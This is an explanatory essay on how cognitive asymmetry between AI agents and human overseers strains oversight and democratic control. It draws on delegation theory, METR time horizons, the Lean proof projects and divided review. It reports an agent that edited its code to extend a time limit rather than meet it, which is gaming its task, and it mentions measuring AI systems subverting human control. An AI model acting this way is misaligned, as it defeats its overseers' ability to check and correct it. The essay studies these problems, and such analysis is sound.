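# Cognitive asymmetry between AI systems and their human overseers, and what it means for democratic control

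## What human oversight of AI assumes

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means watching an AI system, judging what it does and, where necessary, correcting or stopping it. The overseer can be the user of a program, an engineer at the company that runs it, a regulator or a parliament. Lawmakers and AI companies rely on oversight to guard against the harm that AI systems can cause. Oversight also matters for democratic control, because officials and companies use AI systems to make decisions about people, and citizens lose some control over those decisions if they have no means of overseeing the systems.

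Both jobs get harder when the system can take in more information than its overseers can, consider more of it at once and reason about it faster. A lasting difference of this kind between two parties is called a cognitive asymmetry. Unlike an ordinary information gap, it doesn't close when one party tells the other what it knows, because the listener could not use all of that information. How much damage it does depends on what oversight required of people in the first place, which is less than one might expect.

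### AI agents

AI agents are the hardest AI systems to oversee. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, summarises a definition from one of its expert groups in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*. Under this definition, AI agents perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, use tools as needed to reach specific goals, and adapt as circumstances change. The group uses the term "agentic AI" only for several agents that divide up a complex objective and work on it together for long periods.

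In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe an AI agent as a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, joined to an "action layer" that connects the model to tools, memory and outside services. The user states a goal in ordinary language. The model interprets the goal and breaks it into steps, which the action layer carries out by running code, editing files or using a web browser. When a step fails or turns up something unexpected, the model revises the plan. At the end, the user has a result and, usually, a record of what the agent did.

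People have always handed tasks to machines, but they also give an AI agent discretion over how to do them. The agent has to turn a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and either step can go wrong. Passi and Singh cite a 2024 test by the company Sakana AI of an agent for automating scientific research. When an experiment exceeded the time limit, the testers wanted the agent to make it run faster, but the agent edited the code to extend the limit.

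*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a more everyday case. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, with instructions to stock things employees would want, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. The agent found suppliers for the speciality drinks people asked for, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who pushed for them. By the end of the month the shop had lost money. A later version, with better models and a second agent acting as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but it then lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters. The sums were trivial and agents have improved a great deal since, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the trouble did not lie in any single wrong output.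 An overseer who checked one sale at a time could have approved most of them.

### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) draws on research into how boards of directors supervise companies to distinguish control from oversight, two terms that people often use interchangeably. Under this distinction, control happens at the operational level, when someone sets a limit in advance or steps in while the system runs. Oversight happens at the level of policy and governance, after the fact, or both, and includes audits, log reviews, appeals against automated decisions and liability for damage. In the vending machine's case, a rule in the payment software that blocks any sale below cost would be control, and a monthly review of the accounts would be oversight.

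Oversight can prevent harm only through control. A tester who discovers a dangerous flaw before launch has prevented nothing until somebody changes or restricts the system. The boundary between oversight and control also depends partly on how one chooses to define the system, as Manheim and Homewood admit. A quality inspector at the end of an automated production line is an overseer if the line is treated as a separate machine, but a means of control if the line and inspector are treated as a single system.

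Most writers, and the EU's AI Act, use "oversight" more broadly, to cover stop buttons as well as audits. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of this kind, developed at a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when its processes, its outputs or the setting in which it is used create a risk. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Overseers can also work at different distances from the system. In a hospital, a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report needs to be quick. A designer who watches performance across thousands of scans for signs of decline and a compliance officer who orders retraining in response to patients' complaints are also overseers,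 but they don't need to be quick.

None of them has to approve every decision, either. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a process and in a position to intervene in it to reduce the risks substantially. Such a person is "on the loop". A person is "in the loop" when the process cannot continue without their input. Being in the loop may provide no safeguard, though it sounds like the stronger one, because a clerk who has to click "approve" on every case can do so every time without overseeing anything.

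The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) accepts, in its guidance on managing agents, that people cannot approve each action once the chains of action grow long. It recommends human decisions at set points, which developers and users choose according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, with looser requirements for agents that have proved reliable. This is a sensible concession, but it requires somebody to know in advance which of an agent's actions will be risky.

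### Four conditions, and a stop button

What does an overseer need, then? Passi and Singh, drawing on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, name four conditions.

- **Knowledge:** a realistic idea of what the system can do, where it tends to fail and what it is for.
- **Observation:** sight of what the system is actually doing, including its intermediate steps and assumptions, in a form the overseer can interpret.
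- **Control:** the means to direct the system, for instance by limiting its tools and data or by requiring confirmation before certain actions.
- **Timely intervention:** the ability to pause, redirect, roll back or shut down the system before errors pile up.

The fourth depends on the other three. Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they studied mostly provide intervention and some control but neglect knowledge and observation. They suggest this is because a confirmation prompt is much easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

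Suppose the vending machine had a stop button, and its owner sat all day watching a screen of sales. When a metal cube sold, the screen would show an item, a price and a completed payment, just as it would for a can of lemonade. To find a reason to press the button, the owner would have to see what the cube had cost (observation). The owner would also have to know that agents of this sort tend to give way when customers haggle (knowledge), because otherwise a run of small discounts would look like good service. An owner who lacked both could not oversee the machine, and could only leave the button alone or press it at random.

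A rough measure that Manheim and Homewood propose, for cases where nobody has anything better, makes the same point in numbers. It multiplies three rates:

coverage × detection × remediation

Coverage is the share of the system's activity that the checks reach, detection is the share of failures within that activity that they catch, and remediation is the share of caught failures that people then put right. Multiplying the three gives the share of all failures that people correct. With invented figures of 50%, 80% and 90%, this is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, or a little over a third. A perfect stop button that always undid the damage would raise only remediation, bringing the result to 0.40. If detection fell to zero, the result would be zero even with that button. The measure is crude, since it counts a lost dollar and a lost life as one failure each. But it fits what Manheim and Homewood argue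 throughout, that the ability to detect failures is the one thing every form of oversight needs.

They add an observation about *why* reviewers miss things. Some mistakes get past a reviewer who is tired or careless, and a second reviewer may well catch them. Others get past because the reviewer lacks the understanding to recognise that kind of failure, and there further review does not help. Ten people who cannot read a balance sheet are no better at spotting fraud in it than one. (Ten people who each understand a different part of it are another matter.)

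Oversight also assumes that a person has time to notice a problem, understand it and react before harm occurs. Engineers have long handled systems that move too fast for this by setting limits in advance. They can do this for a car's fuel injectors, which no one watches in real time, because they know nearly all the conditions an injector will meet. Manheim and Homewood stress that the method needs a known system and enough feedback. An AI agent with a web browser and a broad goal is much less well understood and provides much less feedback.

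Stopping an AI agent may also come too late to help. The Singapore AI Safety Institute treats the ability to reverse an agent's actions as part of the ability to interrupt it, and makes whoever runs the agent's working environment responsible for undoing its effects. A bank can often recover a fraudulent transfer, but an email containing someone's medical records can't be taken back.

### What makes control democratic

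A company could meet all four conditions for its own agents and still answer to nobody outside the company. Democratic control goes further than these conditions. It is the continuing power of citizens, directly or through representatives, to authorise, question, change and withdraw the exercise of power over them.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability* (2024), sets two thresholds for democratic control of AI. The "weak" one covers only the state's own use of AI and has three requirements. Governments must be open about which systems they use. They must use them under valid laws that voters can influence through fair elections. And an authority independent of the executive must supervise this use, with powers to audit, censure and correct. The model for this authority is the separate "control" branch of government that the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen proposed. Bogiatzis-Gibbons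 judged that no existing regime was likely to meet even this weak threshold. Even the public registers of AI systems in Helsinki and Amsterdam often left out basic figures on accuracy.

The "strong" threshold also covers private systems and gives a say to the people a system affects. For software that tracks warehouse workers, this might mean national rules on tracking, along with on-site workers' representatives who have a say in how managers use the software. Bogiatzis-Gibbons would give citizens' assemblies the broader questions, such as whether to use AI in child protection at all.

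An obvious objection is that most citizens will never understand AI well enough to control it. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that they don't need to. The public has no call to pick accuracy metrics or training data. Its part is to settle which values a system should serve, to examine what experts claim about its effects, and to make rules that bind. Competing experts should give evidence, so that no one group of them captures the proceedings. (Whether citizens are also owed reasons they can follow is a separate dispute, about what philosophers call public reason.)

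This is a good reply for the systems Bogiatzis-Gibbons mostly discusses, such as software that flags welfare claims as possible fraud, because outside experts can study such software and argue over the evidence. But the reply shifts the burden of understanding from citizens to experts, so it works as long as there are experts who can tell what a system does and have reason to report it honestly.

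### The chain of delegation

Political scientists describe arrangements like this as delegation, in which a principal hands a task to a delegate who acts on the principal's behalf. Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, analysed parliamentary government as a set of such relationships, and the chain can be extended to an AI agent. Citizens elect a legislature, which passes a law and charges a regulator with enforcing it. The regulator sets the terms on which a company may offer or run AI agents. An operator at the company, or at one of its customers, gives an agent a goal, and the agent acts.

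The line is a simplification. A company is hardly the regulator's delegate in the usual sense, since it pursues its own business within limits that the regulator enforces. Often, several companies are involved. The EU's AI Act divides duties between the firm that supplies the underlying model, the firm that builds a system on it and the firm that uses the system. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing gaps in what these firms know about one another's part. Still, each link depends on the assumption that the party above can judge the party below.

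Human oversight assumes that overseers can tell beneficial actions from harmful ones. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) examines what happens when they can't. It responds to the sociologist Max Weber's worry that expert officials keep what they know to themselves, so that a legislature that delegates to them in effect gives up its power. Lupia and McCubbins argue that a legislature that can still reward and punish its delegate loses control exactly when the delegate knows so much more about the consequences of its actions that legislators cannot tell which ones are beneficial and which are harmful, because the power to punish is then useless.

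Legislators can find out what a delegate is doing in three ways, each with a drawback. They can monitor the delegate directly, which takes the time that delegation was supposed to save. They can ask the delegate, who knows the answer but may not want to give it. Or they can listen to an informed third party, who may be biased. Lupia and McCubbins argued that although anyone who reports to a legislature can lie, not everyone has a motive to, and a legislature can design institutions that change people's motives. Legislators who cannot check the substance of a report can therefore still learn from it if they know enough about the incentives of whoever is reporting. On this basis, Lupia and McCubbins concluded that the US Congress could manage officials who knew far more than it did.

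Their argument concerns officials, whose careers and budgets give a legislature some basis for judging their motives. It is much less clear whether anyone can judge the "motives" of software in a comparable way. An operator who cannot tell whether an agent is doing its job has nothing reliable to report to the company. Unless there is another source, the company then has nothing reliable to report to the regulator, and the legislature keeps its power to intervene but has no good grounds for using it.

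A party that delegates a task does not have to be more able than the party it delegates to. Legislatures delegate to central banks because central bankers know more about money. As Rost (2026) writes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, such arrangements work because the principal can monitor the delegate, assess its performance and revoke the delegation. A parliament that could not run a central bank can still read the inflation figures and change the bank's mandate, and it usually has months to do so. Human oversight of AI likewise assumes that overseers can tell when a system goes wrong and act in time, even if they are less able than the system.

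## How AI systems and their overseers differ, and by how much

An overseer can be at a disadvantage to an AI system in at least four ways, which people often confuse. The overseer may lack information because nobody passed on the relevant facts, or have the facts but lack the expertise to see what they imply. The system may have higher throughput, meaning it works faster, produces more and does many jobs in parallel. It may also have greater reasoning capacity, meaning it can weigh more considerations at once and follow a longer chain of argument. Disclosure, training and extra staff each address only some of these differences.

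### What disclosure, training and staff can fix

A difference in information is the easiest to remove. If the owner of a vending machine doesn't know what the AI agent paid for the stock, someone can hand over the invoices. The remedy is clear, even though companies may refuse to disclose information or may send a regulator more documents than it can read.

A gap in expertise takes longer to close than a gap in information. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, Max Weber wrote that the political master of a ministry is an amateur facing trained experts, whether that master is an elected parliament, a president or the voters themselves. A parliament can obtain information its officials withhold by demanding files and questioning the officials under oath, and Weber wanted the German parliament to have that power. Access to the files doesn't give a deputy the expertise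 of a railway engineer, but the parliament can train its staff or hire an engineer to ask the questions.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments currently struggle to supply. Governing an agent that works across many fields also requires several kinds of experts and a way to combine what they know.

If an AI agent makes 500 decisions a day and a reviewer can check 50, ten reviewers can keep up. But more reviewers don't help when a single action is over before anyone can react. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but they might need far longer to understand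 it than the machine needed to act, and their criticism would then come too late. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall but cannot brake in time. More passengers would not stop the car any sooner. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they can't interrupt had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

More information, training and staff do not reliably remove a difference in reasoning capacity. Suppose a decision depends on thirty considerations, each of which changes the weight of the others. An overseer with every document, the right degree and ten equally qualified colleagues could still be unable to think it through, because one person has to consider all thirty together. Psychologists often estimate that a person can keep about four separate items in mind at once. People work around this limit by using notes, diagrams and equations, and by learning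 to treat many items as one, as a chess player does with a familiar position. Training therefore reduces the difference somewhat, but nobody knows how much these methods can achieve.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines. METR is a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. It pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. In simplified notation, the curve is

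p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The time horizon is therefore the length of task, in human time, that the agent completes half the time.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

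The horizon measures how hard a task is, and an agent usually needs much less time than the horizon to do it. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. Work that would take a professional more than three working days can therefore reach the overseer within one. Agents also fail about half the time on tasks of that length, so someone has to find out which attempts failed.

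METR tries to include only tasks that people cannot easily split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The time horizon therefore mostly excludes throughput and comes closer than most tests to measuring reasoning capacity, though it also measures a good deal of expertise.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

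Tenfold increases in task length also differ in how much difficulty they add. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Current horizons are well beyond this easier range, so it cannot explain their recent growth.

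A more serious doubt is whether the horizons apply to ordinary work, which is less tidy than METR's self-contained tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

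Models are also weaker at tasks where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Overseers may still be more capable than models at this kind of work. This makes oversight possible but laborious, since an agent that works fast and judges poorly gives its overseer more to correct.

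### When the answer key is wrong

Theoretical physics allows a cleaner comparison with human experts. *TheoPhysEval* (Raju, 2026) presents 50 unpublished research problems with answers that people can check. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but an expert in a neighbouring specialty would need considerably longer. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could search the literature and write code, got 98% of the final answers right at an average cost of under $3 each. Most readers could not mark these answers. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a question about what happens at the "diabolical point" of a certain family of one-dimensional quantum systems.

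Removing the agents' web search and background papers made little difference to their accuracy, which Raju takes as a sign that the models had memorised much of the literature. If so, a model brings to every problem expertise that human physicists divide among many specialties.

The experts who set the problems had trouble keeping ahead of the models. *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, dates the test to spring 2026, when Raju gave a model one unpublished problem. The model got it wrong but solved it after a few hints. Raju and colleagues then spent about half a year collecting problems, and had to make them harder with each new generation of models. When they showed Astra the official answers to some problems it had apparently got wrong, it still responded that the people were mistaken. Several of the setters checked their work and found small errors.

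An overseer who trusted the answer key would have replaced correct results with incorrect ones. The setters avoided this because, unlike most overseers, they had solved the problems themselves and could recheck their calculations.

Older physics tests had the same fault on a larger scale. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) describes an audit by Yale University physicists of tests on which leading models had done badly. The physicists reviewed 250 answers marked wrong and found a genuine physics error by the model in only 12, according to *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (The News International, 2026). After they fixed the flawed questions, scores that had been as low as 30% rose to as much as 94%. An overseer who intervened at every apparent mistake would have been right to do so about one time in twenty.

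But the physicists could recognise the errors once they looked for them. These results are evidence of a large difference in expertise, speed and cost, but not of reasoning that people can't follow. Sous adds that in longer research projects models still drift, forget what they have already established and have trouble choosing a useful next step.

### Two very large proofs

Two recent mathematics projects give a better idea of throughput. Both formalised proofs, which means rewriting them in a programming language so that a computer can check every step. They used Lean, whose checker can confirm that a proof is correct without anyone reading it.

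The first project dealt with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Mathematicians expected formalising the theorem to take years, but Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents running its model Claude finished in 11 days. The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 30,300 smaller theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500.

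The agents failed in their first attempts because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the researcher in charge, Tianyi Peng, moved them to a platform that kept a map of which theorems depended on which. The agents used the map to decide what to prove next, and searched plain-language descriptions of existing results to find ones they could reuse. Peng's only mathematical input was an occasional brief instruction, such as to finish a particular theorem soon.

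The second project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, was bigger. The classification is a complete list of the building blocks of symmetry, and its original proof covers about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) describes how Axiom's system divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. People played a larger part than in the Fermat project, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors.

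The formalisation exposed many small errors in the published articles and departed from them in 34 ways that Axiom considered noteworthy. The most substantial departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, whose 1986 proof had been in print for forty years. The proof relied on a false claim, as 虎嗅网 explains, and repairing it required a new theorem, which the Axiom team proved with help from two specialists in the field.

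The Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification of finite simple groups, provides a human baseline. Formalising it took 15 people six years, according to 韩 (2026), *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, a Chinese newspaper report about an earlier AI system. That system formalised the same theorem and three others in about seven months. The article, published on 3 September 2026, described a full formalisation of the classification as still a very long way off, but Axiom announced one on 26 October.

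In both projects the agents mostly followed arguments that mathematicians had already worked out. Claude's version of the Fermat proof, for instance, follows three other mathematicians' simplified account of Wiles's proof. The projects therefore provide much stronger evidence about throughput than about reasoning capacity.

### How many readers would it take?

Could people have kept up by reading? Reviewers can cover a body of work if

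volume ≤ reviewers × rate × time available

At an assumed 500 words a page, the 15,000 pages of the original classification contain 7.5 million words. In a 2019 review of reading studies, the psychologist Marc Brysbaert put the average reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, one person would need about 525 hours to read the pages. The 24 days of Axiom's project contain about 17 working days, or 137 hours for someone who reads eight hours a day, so four full-time readers could keep pace.

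However, a page of a proof takes longer to understand than a page of a magazine article. At one page an hour, a reasonable guess for difficult mathematics, the same pages take 15,000 hours and need about 110 readers, slightly more than the number of mathematicians who wrote them.

The volume of text is the same in both cases, but the second requires almost 29 times as many readers because they have to understand what they read. The history of Wiles's proof suggests that even an hour a page may be too fast. Someone reading at 238 words a minute would finish the 129-page published version in four and a half hours. But when Wiles announced a first version in 1993, several mathematicians spent two months checking it before one of them asked the question that exposed a critical gap.

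The effort of review falls just as sharply when an overseer doesn't need to understand the work. That need affects the effort more than volume does. Claude's agents produced about six billion tokens (the word fragments in which language models write) during the Fermat project. At three-quarters of a word per token, one full-time reader would need more than 150 years to finish them. But no one has to read them to establish that the theorem is true, because Lean has checked the proof.

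Expertise and reasoning capacity also enter the formula because they affect the reading rate. Someone without training in group theory might read only a page of it a week, but more staff or training can make up for that. If readers cannot follow the argument at all, their rate is zero, and adding more of them does not help.

### The oversight gap

The reading-load formula compares how much review a body of work needs with how much people can provide. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar but broader comparison for AI companies that use AI to carry out their own research. It defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Oversight here means both understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing AI-written code for errors.

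They also distinguish the oversight a company achieves from its capacity for oversight, which includes expert staff and monitoring tools. A company with twenty qualified reviewers has plenty of capacity, but if they spend all their time building the next model, its oversight gap is still wide.

Automation could narrow the gap. If AI systems write the code and run the experiments, researchers have more time to review the results. AI systems also leave detailed logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. AI tools may take over some of the checking. If more capable systems make fewer mistakes than people, their work may also need less oversight. Chan and colleagues draw an analogy with modern programming languages, which let developers write more complex software than they could in machine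 instructions and still get roughly the behaviour they intended.

Automation could also widen the gap. AI systems produce more experiments, code and decisions for people to review, and some of the results may use mathematics that the reviewers don't know. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot errors because they no longer do the work themselves. Faster progress also leaves less time to think and raises the stakes of each decision, since the next model may be a much bigger step than the last.

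Chan and colleagues leave open which effects will be stronger. The reading-load formula gives some reason to worry about relying on the time that automation frees up. A researcher who goes from ten hours of review a week to forty has quadrupled the time available, but can't do so again. A tenfold increase in the volume to review would exceed that gain, unless better tools speed up review or the work needs less checking. The researcher may also spend the extra hours making AI more capable, which increases the need for oversight.

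METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, as reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The estimate is uncertain, ranging from roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's part in the research.

There is no agreed figure for the oversight gap. Oversight costs money and slows research, and people disagree about how much is worth having, so Chan and colleagues track changes in the need for oversight without trying to determine its absolute level. They propose that companies record how researchers divide their time, how often they use AI in high-stakes decisions, what AI systems have permission to do and how often those systems subvert human control. They also suggest reviewing past work to see how well oversight performed.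 This is the most direct test of the five measures and, by their account, takes the most effort, but it can count only the errors that somebody eventually recognises.

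## Integration across domains and the limits of dividing up the review

Hardly any member of parliament reads a whole national budget closely. The health committee takes the health chapter, the defence committee takes defence, and companies and regulators divide complicated work in much the same way. The reading-load formula was also based on dividing the 15,000 pages among 110 readers. Dividing the work is effective as long as each fault lies within a single part. Some faults exist only in how the parts combine, so every specialist can review their own part perfectly and still miss them.

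Integration across domains means combining facts from many fields in one judgement, so that the result depends on how they interact. If an AI agent can combine more fields at once than any person can, and each of its reviewers checks only one field, they might approve the medical facts, the legal reasoning and the costings without anyone examining the judgement that combined them. This possibility is the basis of an argument against relying on committees of experts to oversee AI agents. The argument depends on two claims. The first, which simple arithmetic is enough to prove, is that divided review misses faults in how the fields are combined. The second is that AI systems are better than people at combining fields.

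### Three reasonable rules

An AI agent drafts a package of rules for working families, and three ministries review it. The finance ministry checks the income tax, which takes 30% of extra earnings. The housing ministry checks a benefit that shrinks by 40% of extra earnings, and the family ministry checks childcare support that shrinks by 35%. Each ministry asks whether its own rule leaves people with more than half of what they earn, and each rule passes. But a household that earns 100 more keeps

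100 − 30 − 40 − 35 = −5

and so ends up 5 worse off for working more.

Reviewing the rules in pairs would not have caught the loss, because only all three together produce one. Tax and the housing benefit together leave the household with 30 of the extra 100, tax and childcare support leave 35, and the two benefits leave 25. The loss also depends on how the ministries define income. If the housing ministry counted income after tax, and the family ministry counted what remained after both the tax and the housing cut, the household would keep 100 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.65 = 27.3. The percentages would be the same, so a reviewer who knew only those could not tell a gain from a loss.

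Still, anyone who sees all three rules can add them up, and finance ministries run computer models of sample households to catch cases like this. The example shows that somebody has to be responsible for the total, but not that the total is beyond human understanding.

People sometimes confuse a failure to act on information with an inability to put it together. *The Human Governance Problem* (Atreides, 2023) argues that government has outgrown human "cognitive bandwidth" and that specialists leave unnoticed gaps between their fields. One of its examples is the Colorado River, from which American states have allocated 15 million acre-feet of water a year under arrangements that began in 1922, although the average flow is well below that. Finding this gap only requires comparing two numbers. The allocations lasted for decades, which looks more like a failure to act on the total than an inability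 to work it out.

### An outcome that no single part reveals

In a more abstract case, a reviewer who looks at only one part of a plan learns nothing about whether the plan causes harm. The plan has several parts, each of which is "yes" or "no", independently and with equal likelihood, and it causes harm if the number of yeses is odd.

With three parts there are eight equally likely combinations, and four of them contain an odd number of yeses. A reviewer who learns that the first part is "yes" can rule out four combinations. Of the four that remain, two are harmful. The chance of harm was one half before the review and it is still one half:

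P(odd | first part is yes) = P(odd) = 1/2

The same holds for a plan with a hundred parts, even for a reviewer who has seen ninety-nine of them. If harm depended instead on a majority of yeses, a specialist who saw only one of three answers and found it was "yes" could raise the estimated probability of harm from 1/2 to 3/4, so a partial view would be useful. Most practical problems are probably closer to the majority case.

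The odd-number case also becomes easy once the reviewers pool what they know, because a clerk can count the yeses. But the clerk has to know that an odd number is what matters. Without that knowledge, the reviewers have to search for the combination that causes harm, and the search grows quickly. Among n parts there are

n(n − 1)/2

pairs, since each part can pair with n − 1 others and this would count every pair twice. Ten parts make 45 pairs, 30 make 435 and 100 make 4,950. Thirty parts also make 4,060 groups of three, and more than a billion groups of two or more.

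Institutions avoid much of this by having every unit report to a central office. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) compares the n links that such an office needs with the n(n − 1) links among units that all deal directly with one another, counting each direction separately. For 30 units, that is 30 links instead of 870. The difficulty then moves to the people in the central office, who have to make sense of everything they receive.

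### How much one person can combine

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, measured how many interacting variables a person can consider together. They gave 30 academics bar graphs of invented data on everyday topics and asked them to pick the wording that correctly described each graph. In one example, people preferred fresh cakes to frozen ones, more strongly for carrot cake than for chocolate. Harder problems added variables, so the effect of flavour might itself depend on another feature of the cake. Every variable had only two values, and the participants were used to reading such data.

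The researchers designed the problems to be hard to split into smaller ones. They also kept the amount of reading equal, for instance by comparing one four-variable problem with two three-variable problems that had the same total number of bars. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three variables to four. With five, the participants did no better than chance. In a University of Queensland (2005) press release, Halford recalled comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

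That participant noticed the overload, but Halford was more concerned that an overloaded person may fall back on a simpler version of the task, leave something out and make the wrong decision. An overseer who gives up can call for help, but one who has unknowingly simplified the problem sees no reason to and signs the approval.

The experiment used a single kind of puzzle and deliberately blocked the methods people normally use to cope. One such method is chunking, which means treating many items as one, as chess players do. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the limit on memory at three to five items for young adults, and each chunk counts as one item. People who have learned words in pairs can recall about as many pairs as single words, so they recall about twice as many words. In *How many variables can we track?*, Granneman quotes the example of a baker who treats creaming butter, sugar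 and egg together as a single step.

Chunking hides the details inside each chunk. A baker who thinks of several steps as one isn't thinking about how less sugar would change the baking time. Likewise, an official can treat the housing benefit and childcare support as one item called "family benefits". This helps if the official remembers that families lose 75% of any extra earnings through reduced benefits, but does harm if the official keeps only an impression that the benefits are generous.

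Written aids get around the limit in a different way. Halford's participants had the data in front of them, so their main difficulty was relating the variables to one another, not remembering them. Someone with a pencil, enough time and the right method could work out one difference, write it down, compare it with the next and eventually solve a five-variable problem. The rough limit of four therefore applies only to variables that people relate in their heads. But an overseer who doesn't know which differences matter lacks the method and can't use written aids this way.

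### A warehouse that people cannot navigate

People have already handed some of this work to computers. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* describes Amazon warehouses that use a "chaotic storage" algorithm. A traditional warehouse keeps books with books and furniture with furniture, so a new employee can guess where to look. In the Amazon warehouses, each item gets a barcode and goes wherever there is space, so very different products end up side by side. When an order comes in, the algorithm plots a route through the shelves and a worker follows it.

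The workers know what the system is for, and they could understand the reason for any single placement, which is that the shelf had room. But no person can keep track of all the barcodes and all the free space, so the workers cannot find their way around without the algorithm.

When an algorithm decides where a warehouse stores its goods, a manager can still check it by picking a hundred barcodes at random and seeing whether the items are where the algorithm put them, or by counting how many orders go out wrong. It is harder to stop depending on the algorithm. Being able to switch a system off is less useful when people cannot take over its work. If the manager loses confidence in the algorithm and switches it off, nobody can find the goods.

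Danaher expects something similar in government, where it would threaten the legitimacy of public decisions. The algorithms there would also depend on one another. Programmers build new ones on top of older ones that other teams wrote, and the useful result comes from their interaction. A team that understood its own program perfectly could still be unable to explain the final result.

### Why dividing usually works

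Specialists manage fairly well despite the problems that combinations cause. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, offered an explanation in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Many complex systems are what he called nearly decomposable, meaning that the components within each part interact strongly, while the parts interact only weakly with one another. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends only on their aggregate behavior.

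Simon illustrated this with a building of well-insulated rooms, each divided by thin partitions into cubicles. Heat spreads quickly through a room but slowly between rooms. Someone studying one room can ignore the others for a few hours, and after that needs only their average temperatures, because the temperatures of individual cubicles in the other rooms make almost no difference.

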